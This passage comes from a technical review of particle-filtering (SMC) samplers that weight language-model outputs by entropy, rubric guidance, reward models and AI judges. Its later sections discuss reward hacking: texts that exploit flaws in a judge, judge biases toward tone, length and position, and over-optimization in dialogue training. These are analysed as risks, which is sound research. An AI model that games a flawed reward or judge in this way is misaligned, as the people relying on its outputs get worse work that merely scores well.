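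The paper attributes the method's success to the tail containing the answer, but in its ablation, removing the final answer before computing the entropy raised accuracy by about one point. The useful signal must therefore lie in the reasoning before the answer, so the method may also work for tasks that have no short final answer.

A test on engineering drawings comes closer to such tasks, although it still has correct answers, which are slow to check. The model writes code for a three-dimensional shape shown in an image, and checking the result means building the shape and measuring its overlap with the correct one. Choosing among 128 attempts by entropy, without running that check, raised the overlap from 0.39 to 0.47. The best of the 128 reached 0.88, so choosing by entropy achieved only a small part of the available improvement.

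Entropy seems to be better at finding hard problems than good answers. Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues called a problem hard if at most two of 32 attempts were correct. On five mathematics exams, a randomly chosen hard problem had a higher average entropy than a randomly chosen easier one 79% to 95% of the time. They suggest using average entropy to decide which problems should get more computation.

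### Resampling by entropy

Intrinsic particle filtering applies the same idea during generation. Each particle writes 128 tokens, the sampler averages their entropy, and the weight becomes

w ← w × exp(−H).

In the example with openings A and B, the first token has the same entropy for every particle, so it doesn't change their relative weights. The second token's entropy is 0 after A and log 6 after B, so the factors are 1 and 1/6. Multiplying the base model's probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 by these factors gives A a share of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80, close to the power target's 0.73.

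The algorithm standardizes the entropies, by subtracting their mean over the particles and dividing by their standard deviation, and then applies a softmax, rather than using these weights directly. In the main text's formula, the standardized entropy has a positive sign, which would give the least confident particles the most weight. The algorithm in the appendix has a minus sign, which agrees with exp(−H) and with the rest of the paper's description of the method, so the formula in the main text is almost certainly a misprint.

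Standardizing also discards the size of the differences. With two particles, the standardized values are always −1 and +1, so the more confident particle is favored by e², or 7.4 to 1. This ratio is the same for entropies of 0.1 and 0.9, where exp(−H) would give 2.2 to 1, and for 0.30 and 0.31, where it would give 1.01 to 1. With more particles the ratio varies, but a step on which all of them are about equally confident can still produce very unequal weights. The paper states that its weights are heuristic, not calibrated likelihoods, and that the method does not recover a true posterior over correct solutions.

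The main test compared 16 particles with 16 independent samples on the highest-entropy quarter of the problems in each AIME exam. The table gives the average percentage of correct solutions and the accuracy of a majority vote over the 16.

| Exam | Independent samples | Entropy resampling | Vote, independent | Vote, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 17.0 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| 2025 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
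| 2026 | 5.6 | 14.7 | 3.6 | 17.9 |

The share of correct solutions rose by 6.1 points on average. A quarter of an exam is only seven or eight problems, and results varied widely between runs. On the 2026 exam, they ranged from 4.9% to 26.3% with resampling and from 2.0% to 10.5% without. Resampling took about twice as long, 68 seconds per problem instead of 33, because generation pauses every 128 tokens until all the particles have caught up. In the same time, the model could have written 32 independent solutions.

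In the successful cases, resampling copied a correct solution that was already among the particles. One problem was to count the ways of rearranging six objects that return them to their original order after six repetitions. Of 16 independent samples, 12 gave the answer 1 and four gave the correct answer, 396. With resampling, 15 of 16 particles were correct.

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer. On a problem about placing chips on a grid, only one of 32 samples was correct, and ten of the wrong ones had lower tail entropy, meaning the model was more confident in them. A model that has learned the same mistake in many forms can repeat it fluently, and confidence-based weights then favor the mistake. They would also favor a conventional but wrong interpretation of a colleague's remark.

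### Guidance from a hint or a rubric

For problems that the model almost always gets wrong, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues add outside information. Their third method, particle distillation, runs a second copy of the same model, the guide, whose prompt also contains a hint or a grading rubric. During the first part of the text, the sampler mixes the two copies' scores for the next token (their logits, or unnormalized log-probabilities):

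α × logits without the hint + (1 − α) × logits with the hint.

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the power. According to the paper, the mixture should start near the guide and move toward the unguided model, but the printed algorithm lowers α from almost 1 to 0, which moves the mixture the other way. A worked example in the appendix applies α to the guide's logits instead, so the mixture moves in the stated direction.

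After this phase, the unguided copy writes alone, and the sampler weights each particle by how closely the two copies agree:

w ← w × exp(−KL(p ‖ q)),

where p is the next-token distribution without the hint and q the one with it. This is different from the weight SMC would use to sample from the guide, q(y)/p(y) for the chosen token y. Suppose a rubric says that the response should tell the patient to see a doctor. At some point the model gives this advice with probability 0.2 without the rubric and 0.8 with it. The standard weight would be 4 for a particle that gives the advice and 0.25 for one that doesn't. The KL divergence is 0.83, so both particles get exp(−0.83) = 0.44. Any reward for giving the advice has to come later, if the guide stops pushing for it once it is in the text. Meanwhile, a particle that fills space with pleasantries can score well, because the rubric hardly changes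 what comes next.

The printed algorithm also exponentiates twice, once to compute exp(−d) from the standardized divergence d and again in the softmax. A particle two standard deviations below the average divergence would outweigh an average particle by about 600 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 for a single exponential. If the experiments used this version, the population would quickly fill with copies. In the worked example, the chip problem with a hint that supplies the main idea of the solution, the eight particles appear to contain only three different solutions. Two are correct and five give the same wrong answer.

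On five mathematics exams, eight guided particles had a weighted average of 45.0% to 46.4%, compared with 41.6% for unguided samples. The guided runs used hints from a stronger model, and the hints didn't contain the final answer. The average varied with the kind of hint and whether the sampler mixed logits. The table in the main text shows larger gains because it takes the best of these four versions separately for each exam, which requires knowing the answers.

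### A hundred medical conversations

The paper's main evidence beyond verifiable tasks comes from HealthBench-Hard, a set of medical conversations, each with an expert rubric listing what a good response should contain. The 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a medical language model, responded to 100 of the conversations, and the 27-billion-parameter version graded each response against the conversation's rubric. The table gives the average score of a single sample and how much each method changed it. "Entropy filtering" is intrinsic particle filtering, and "rubric guidance" is particle distillation with the rubric in the guide's prompt.

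| Theme | Single sample | Entropy selection | Entropy filtering | Rubric guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex responses | 0.362 | 0 | +0.007 | +0.096 |
| Communication | 0.440 | −0.028 | −0.027 | +0.064 |
| Hedging | 0.405 | +0.016 | +0.061 | +0.026 |
| Global health | 0.387 | −0.032 | −0.003 | +0.020 |
| Health data tasks | 0.317 | +0.003 | +0.102 | +0.016 |
| Context seeking | 0.371 | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.029 |
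| Emergency referrals | 0.318 | −0.053 | −0.001 | −0.039 |
| All problems | 0.378 | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.018 |

Entropy filtering raised the overall score by 8.7%, to 0.411, and rubric guidance raised it by 4.8%, to 0.396. The 26.5% gain in the abstract is for rubric guidance on complex responses only. Entropy selection lowered the overall score by 1.5%, and the paper's explanation is that a confident response may not cover everything in the rubric.

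None of these scores has an error bar. The seven themes have about 14 problems each, so a 0.45 improvement on each of three problems would account for the whole gain on complex responses. The paper describes one improvement of that size, from 0.53 to a perfect score on a question about medical coding. No method beat a single sample on emergency referrals, where mistakes may matter most, and rubric guidance lowered the score there by 12%.

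The particle budgets are also uncertain. The main text gives 16 particles for entropy filtering and 8 for rubric guidance, and the introduction emphasizes that 8 guided particles beat 32 independent samples. The appendix instead gives 8 for entropy filtering and 16 for rubric guidance, and its sample responses match those numbers, with labels such as "Particle 8 of 16" for rubric guidance.

Entropy filtering is the better evidence that confidence can help on open-ended tasks, because it never uses the rubric. The remaining doubt is that the grader, a larger model from the same family, may give high scores to responses the smaller model writes confidently, whether or not a doctor would.

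Rubric guidance has a more basic problem, because the guide uses the same criteria as the grader. For example, the rubric for a question about lithium includes drug interactions and a monitoring plan, and the guided response covers both. Despite this advantage, the overall gain was surprisingly small, about half that of entropy filtering, which had no access to the rubric.

### What a fair test would hold back

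In practice, people often have a rubric before they have a response. A hospital may have a checklist for discharge letters, and a charity may have rules for what its helpline can say. If the goal is to follow the checklist, it is fair to show it to the model, and grading by the same checklist measures what the user wants. But the natural comparison is then with a model that has the checklist in its prompt. The baseline in the HealthBench results was not given the rubric, so we can't tell whether the particles and their weights added anything to the instructions.

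HealthBench rubrics are also more specific than most checklists, because experts wrote them for individual conversations. A hospital's general guidelines would include an instruction to mention relevant drug interactions, but they wouldn't list the ones that matter for a patient who hasn't asked a question yet.

A fairer test would split each rubric at random, show the guide one half, and grade the two halves separately. If scores rose only on the visible half, the method would be following instructions. If they rose on the hidden half too, the guidance would have improved the response more generally. Scores on the hidden half could also fall if the visible criteria crowded out other useful content. Every method should get the same computing time, and doctors should grade at least some of the responses without knowing which method wrote them.

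Even hidden criteria may share a mistake with the visible ones if the same person wrote both. Suppose a rubric for interpreting a workplace email gives credit for recognizing that the sender is annoyed. A guide that uses this criterion will steer outputs toward that reading, and a hidden criterion about how to calm the sender down will reward the same reading. If the sender was grateful, both criteria are wrong. Detecting the mistake would require criteria from people who read the email independently, or the sender's own account of what it meant.

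## Weights from human preferences and AI judges

A rubric requires someone to write down in advance what makes a response good, which is hard for a condolence letter. It is easier to show people two letters and ask which one they prefer. A reward model trained on many such choices gives each text a single score, which an SMC sampler can turn into a weight. The score measures preference, so when people disagree, someone has to decide whose preferences count.

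### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every text x a reward r(x). In the form used in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025), the probability that a person prefers text a to text b is

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The odds in favor of a are therefore e^(r(a) − r(b)). If 80 of 100 people prefer letter a, the odds are 4 to 1 and the rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.39. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual way to fit such a model. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, and train the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

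The same difference of 1.39 can mean that everyone finds the two letters close and picks letter a 80% of the time, or that 80 people out of 100 firmly prefer a and the other 20 firmly prefer b. The model also can't represent circular majorities. If three equal groups rank three letters a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, two-thirds of people prefer a to b, two-thirds prefer b to c, and two-thirds prefer c to a. The best-fitting rewards are then all equal, as they would be if nobody had a preference.

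Disagreement is common in practice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) lists agreement rates from early studies of human feedback. Annotators agreed with each other on 68% of pairs in one study and 72% in another, and with the researchers on 77% and 63% in two comparisons. We can't tell from a 68% agreement rate alone whether every pair split people 80 to 20, or whether everyone agreed on 36% of the pairs and people split evenly on the rest, because both would produce that rate.

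### Where the exponential comes from

Developers rarely want the text with the highest reward and nothing else. Korbak and colleagues point out that training purely for reward makes a model put all its probability on the top-scoring text or texts, which they call distribution collapse. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect. The usual remedy is the objective from the comparison with value functions, which penalizes a distribution q for moving away from the base model p:

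J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p).

The divergence is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) under q, so the two terms combine into

J(q) = (1/β) E_q[log(p(x)e^(βr(x)) / q(x))].

Now let g(x) = p(x)e^(βr(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of p(x)e^(βr(x)) over all texts. Replacing p(x)e^(βr(x)) with Z × g(x) gives

J(q) = (1/β) [log Z − KL(q ‖ g)].

Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero only if q equals g, so g is the best possible distribution. Korbak and colleagues use β for the penalty coefficient, which is 1/β here.

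The parameter β controls how strongly preferences shift the target distribution away from the base model. Suppose the base model writes a stock letter 90% of the time and a warmer one 10% of the time, and 80% of people prefer the warmer one. The target probability of the warmer letter is 0.10 at β = 0, 0.31 at β = 1, 0.64 at β = 2 and 0.99 at β = 5. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

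Korbak and colleagues treat choosing this target and approximating it as separate problems. Disagreement between people belongs to the first.

### Two groups and three answers

Suppose two equally large groups score three answers from 0 to 1. The first group gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, the second gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, and both give C 0.4. The base model assigns all three the same probability, and the scores serve directly as potentials. The table compares three possible targets.

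| Target | A | B | C | Average score from readers | Chance that a reader gets an answer they score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 36% |
| Product of the two scores | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 26% |
| Each group's own scores (probabilities for the first group) | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 7% |

Averaging the two groups' scores favors answers that one group loves, while multiplying them favors the answer that neither group hates. We can't determine which rule is right by using more particles. Raising the combined scores to a higher power makes them count for more, which widens the gap between the two rules' results. At the tenth power, C's probability falls to 5% under averaging and rises to 99% under multiplication.

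A programmer might also make this choice without realizing it, by using either the scores or their logarithms as rewards. In the target p(x)exp(βr(x)), adding the groups' rewards multiplies their weights. If the rewards are the scores, the sums are 1.0 each for A and B and 0.8 for C, so A and B beat C, the compromise. If the rewards are the logarithms of the scores, the sums are −2.4 each for A and B and −1.8 for C, so C wins.

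One option is to accept a single pooled reward. A charity that publishes one letter for everybody has to compromise, and a pooled reward at least makes the rule for doing so explicit. But the result depends on who is in the pool. Korbak and colleagues note that most studies of human feedback had hired crowdworkers only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia. They also write that the idea of a ground truth for the reward is problematic because people's preferences are diverse.

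Another option is to use a separate target for each group, which gives readers the answers they like best in the table. The sampler then needs the reader's group as an input. This approach suits matters of taste, such as how formal a letter should be, better than questions about a hidden fact. If two groups disagree about what a colleague meant by a remark, separate targets give each group the interpretation it prefers, whether or not it is true.

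A sampler could also reproduce the spread of opinion, so that a view held by 30% of people appears in about 30% of outputs. SMC is well suited to this because it returns a weighted set of texts. When the base model gives two letters equal probability and β = 1, the Bradley–Terry target matches the vote exactly, so a letter that 80% of people prefer gets a probability of 0.8. The match fails when the base model gives the letters unequal probabilities. In the example with the stock letter, the letter that 80% of people preferred had a probability of only 0.31 at β = 1. Someone who asks once also gets a single draw, which might be the minority view without being labeled as one. Showing several particles with their weights would avoid that.

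### AI judges in place of people

People are too slow to score responses while a model is writing them. A run with 32 particles and 20 scoring steps needs 640 scores for one response, so in practice a reward model or a language model judge has to provide them.

Many judges compare two texts, but each particle needs its own weight. One solution is to compare every particle with the same reference text. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that particle x beats the reference are proportional to e^(r(x)), so the odds raised to the power β are a valid potential. Using the judge's probability instead of the odds would shrink the differences between the best particles. Particles that beat the reference with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 differ by a factor of 11 in odds but only 1.1 in probability.

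Typed decision models, a new type of judge, return such probabilities directly, giving one for each allowed answer in a single pass without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of them with seven language model judges, two from 2024 and five from 2026. Each test started from a pair of responses, one known to be better, and added something that should not change the verdict, such as a fake citation. The researchers measured how often the verdict changed, subtracted how often it changed when they sent the same prompt twice, and called a judge biased if the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above five percentage points.

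Each of the eight typed decision models was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. All of them changed verdicts when the two responses swapped places, which the language model judges of 2026 rarely did. Several also favored a response described as preferred by most people or written by a famous model. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the researchers rewrote the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The responses answered mathematics and science questions, where many readers might also dislike such a tone. The test didn't cover condolence letters, where marking down sadness would be a more serious problem.

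Lukassen and colleagues also found that good calibration did not protect the models from bias. A calibrated judge that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time on average over ordinary responses. Resampling changes the mix of responses the judge sees, because it copies whatever scores well, including texts with features that mislead the judge. Most of the tests mainly flipped verdicts that the judge had been unsure of, but a sampler uses the probability itself, so shifts too small to flip a verdict also matter. If a claimed majority moves a judge's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, the verdict stays the same, but the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.

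Length bias is harder to test than position bias because a judge may either reward or punish padding. The original benchmark padded only the worse responses, which causes mistakes only in judges that reward padding, so Lukassen and colleagues added a test that pads the better responses to detect judges that punish it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that also read images were more vulnerable to length than to position, and that some strongly favored longer responses.

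The same study found that judges tended to score their own responses higher than those of other models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that such results are hard to interpret because a judge's own responses may actually be better. One way to avoid this problem is to change only the label naming a response's author, so that the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias a judge in both directions.

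Self-preference is a particular problem for SMC when the judge is also the base model. If the judge's preference for text it would be likely to write adds c × log p(x) to the reward, the target contains p(x) raised to the power 1 + βc. This has the same effect as the power target in methods based on a model's confidence and favors the same stock phrases.

### How well judges predict expert taste

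Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested AI judges on proposals for AI safety research, much of which can't be checked quickly. Their example is detecting deception, which requires working out what a model believes and intends. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a judge has to pick the one in each pair that an experienced researcher preferred.

Finding preferences stable enough to use as labels took several steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 prompts, and four researchers scored each one. At first, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The revised preferences they held with strong confidence matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least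 two points on a five-point scale, and allowing comparisons across prompts, raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

That 77% comes from comparing scores that different researchers may have given to the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Either way, the filtering removed most of the cases in which experts disagreed, as BigToM's filtering did for questions about beliefs.

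The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst matched them about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so almost none of the models did measurably better than chance. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, has the top score on *TasteVal* (2026), another benchmark of research taste. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that TasteVal mostly tests experimental design and that leaked data may have raised the score.

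Baig and colleagues found two causes of the errors. Swapping the order of the proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt closely, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. This and its overall score imply that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. A result that far below half suggests a consistent preference that the researchers didn't share. Removing the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points.

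More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some models and hurt others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and had no web search. Longer reviews might change the labels as well as the models' scores.

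For a sampler, a judge's confidence matters as much as its accuracy. If a judge is right 60% of the time, the proposal it picks should get 1.5 times the weight of the other. If the judge reports 90% confidence, its pick gets 9 times the weight, and after a few rounds of resampling, nearly all the remaining samples will be copies of that pick.

### Pushing a flawed reward too far

A reward can match human preferences on most texts and still be inaccurate on the ones it scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

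Suppose we rank everything the base model might write by the judge's score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and use the rank as the reward r(x). Suppose also that true quality equals the rank, except that the top 1% of texts exploit a flaw in the judge and are worthless. The table gives the average true quality for best-of-n and for exact samples from p(x)exp(βr(x)).

| n or β | Best-of-n | Exact samples from the target |
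|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both columns rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and for exponential targets like this one, true quality can change direction at most once as n or β grows, so it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They show how similar the two methods are by using a variant of best-of-n called best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. If the base model's rewards are evenly spread, the KL divergence between best-of-Poisson's output and an exponential target with the same average reward is at most 0.007.

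Sampling with SMC at a fixed β has one advantage over best-of-n, which is that adding samples doesn't increase the judge's influence on the output. In best-of-n it does, so going from 10 to 1,000 samples lowers the average quality from 0.81 to almost zero. In SMC with β = 10, a thousand particles bring the average closer to 0.81, and a million would bring it closer still. But the user has to choose β, and β = 100 is as harmful as n = 100 in best-of-n.

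Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 limits the share of flawed texts in the target, provided β is small. If flawed texts make up 1% of the base model's output, they can make up at most 17% of the target at β = 3, even if they all score 1 and everything else scores 0. At β = 10, they could make up more than 99%.

Rewards without an upper limit can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose one text in a million has a reward 30 points higher than all the others because of an error. At β = 1, its weight is about 10¹³ times theirs, so under the target it is about ten million times as probable as all the other texts combined. A sampler with 32 particles would almost never find this text and would seem to work well, while a better sampler would find it. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper cited in *Best-of-Tails* (2026), argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors like this one.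 Even with ordinary errors, the penalty may help less than expected. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty in reinforcement learning experiments gave a higher measured reward at the same distance from the base model, but no more true reward.

Finding a good β requires some measure of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, HedgeTune, needs a set of texts scored with both the flawed reward and the true one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* reduces reward hacking by calibrating the weights of an ensemble, and tests this on mathematics and on questions about images, where answers are available. For letters or advice, the "true" rewards would have to be people's judgments, so someone would again have to choose whose judgments to use.

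Dialogue provides a clear case of over-optimization. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models to produce the next turn of real conversations, in one version using rewards from an AI judge. The judge's scores went up, but the models became worse at predicting what people had actually said. Models that replied directly ended at −4.4 on a measure based on the log-probability of the real replies, where higher is better, and models that reasoned first ended at −10.2. The judge had rewarded length, explicit reasoning and superficial coherence, whereas the real replies were short and relied on context. Training the models to make the real replies more probable worked better, and reasoning then helped. This method needs no judge, but it would not favor kind replies over tactless ones.

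### SMC on dialogue, writing and advice

The dialogue experiment changed the model by training. Hardly any studies have used SMC with preference or judge weights on dialogue, writing or advice. *Sampling for Quality* lists human feedback among the signals that could serve as potentials, but its experiments use code, mathematics and science questions, all with known answers. The nearest tests on open-ended text are the product reviews weighted by a sentiment classifier and the medical conversations graded by rubric. People did not choose between outputs in either case. It is unknown whether people would prefer letters or advice sampled this way to those chosen by best-of-n with the same judge and computing time.

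Such a study would have to deal with unfinished text, since annotators normally compare complete responses. A condolence letter that opens with a funny story about the dead man may look like a mistake until the last paragraph, and a low score based on the opening alone could eliminate it at the first resampling. The lookahead from *Sampling for Quality* would help, but with 16 particles, ten scoring points and two continuations per particle at each point, the judge would have to score 320 letters for each one produced.
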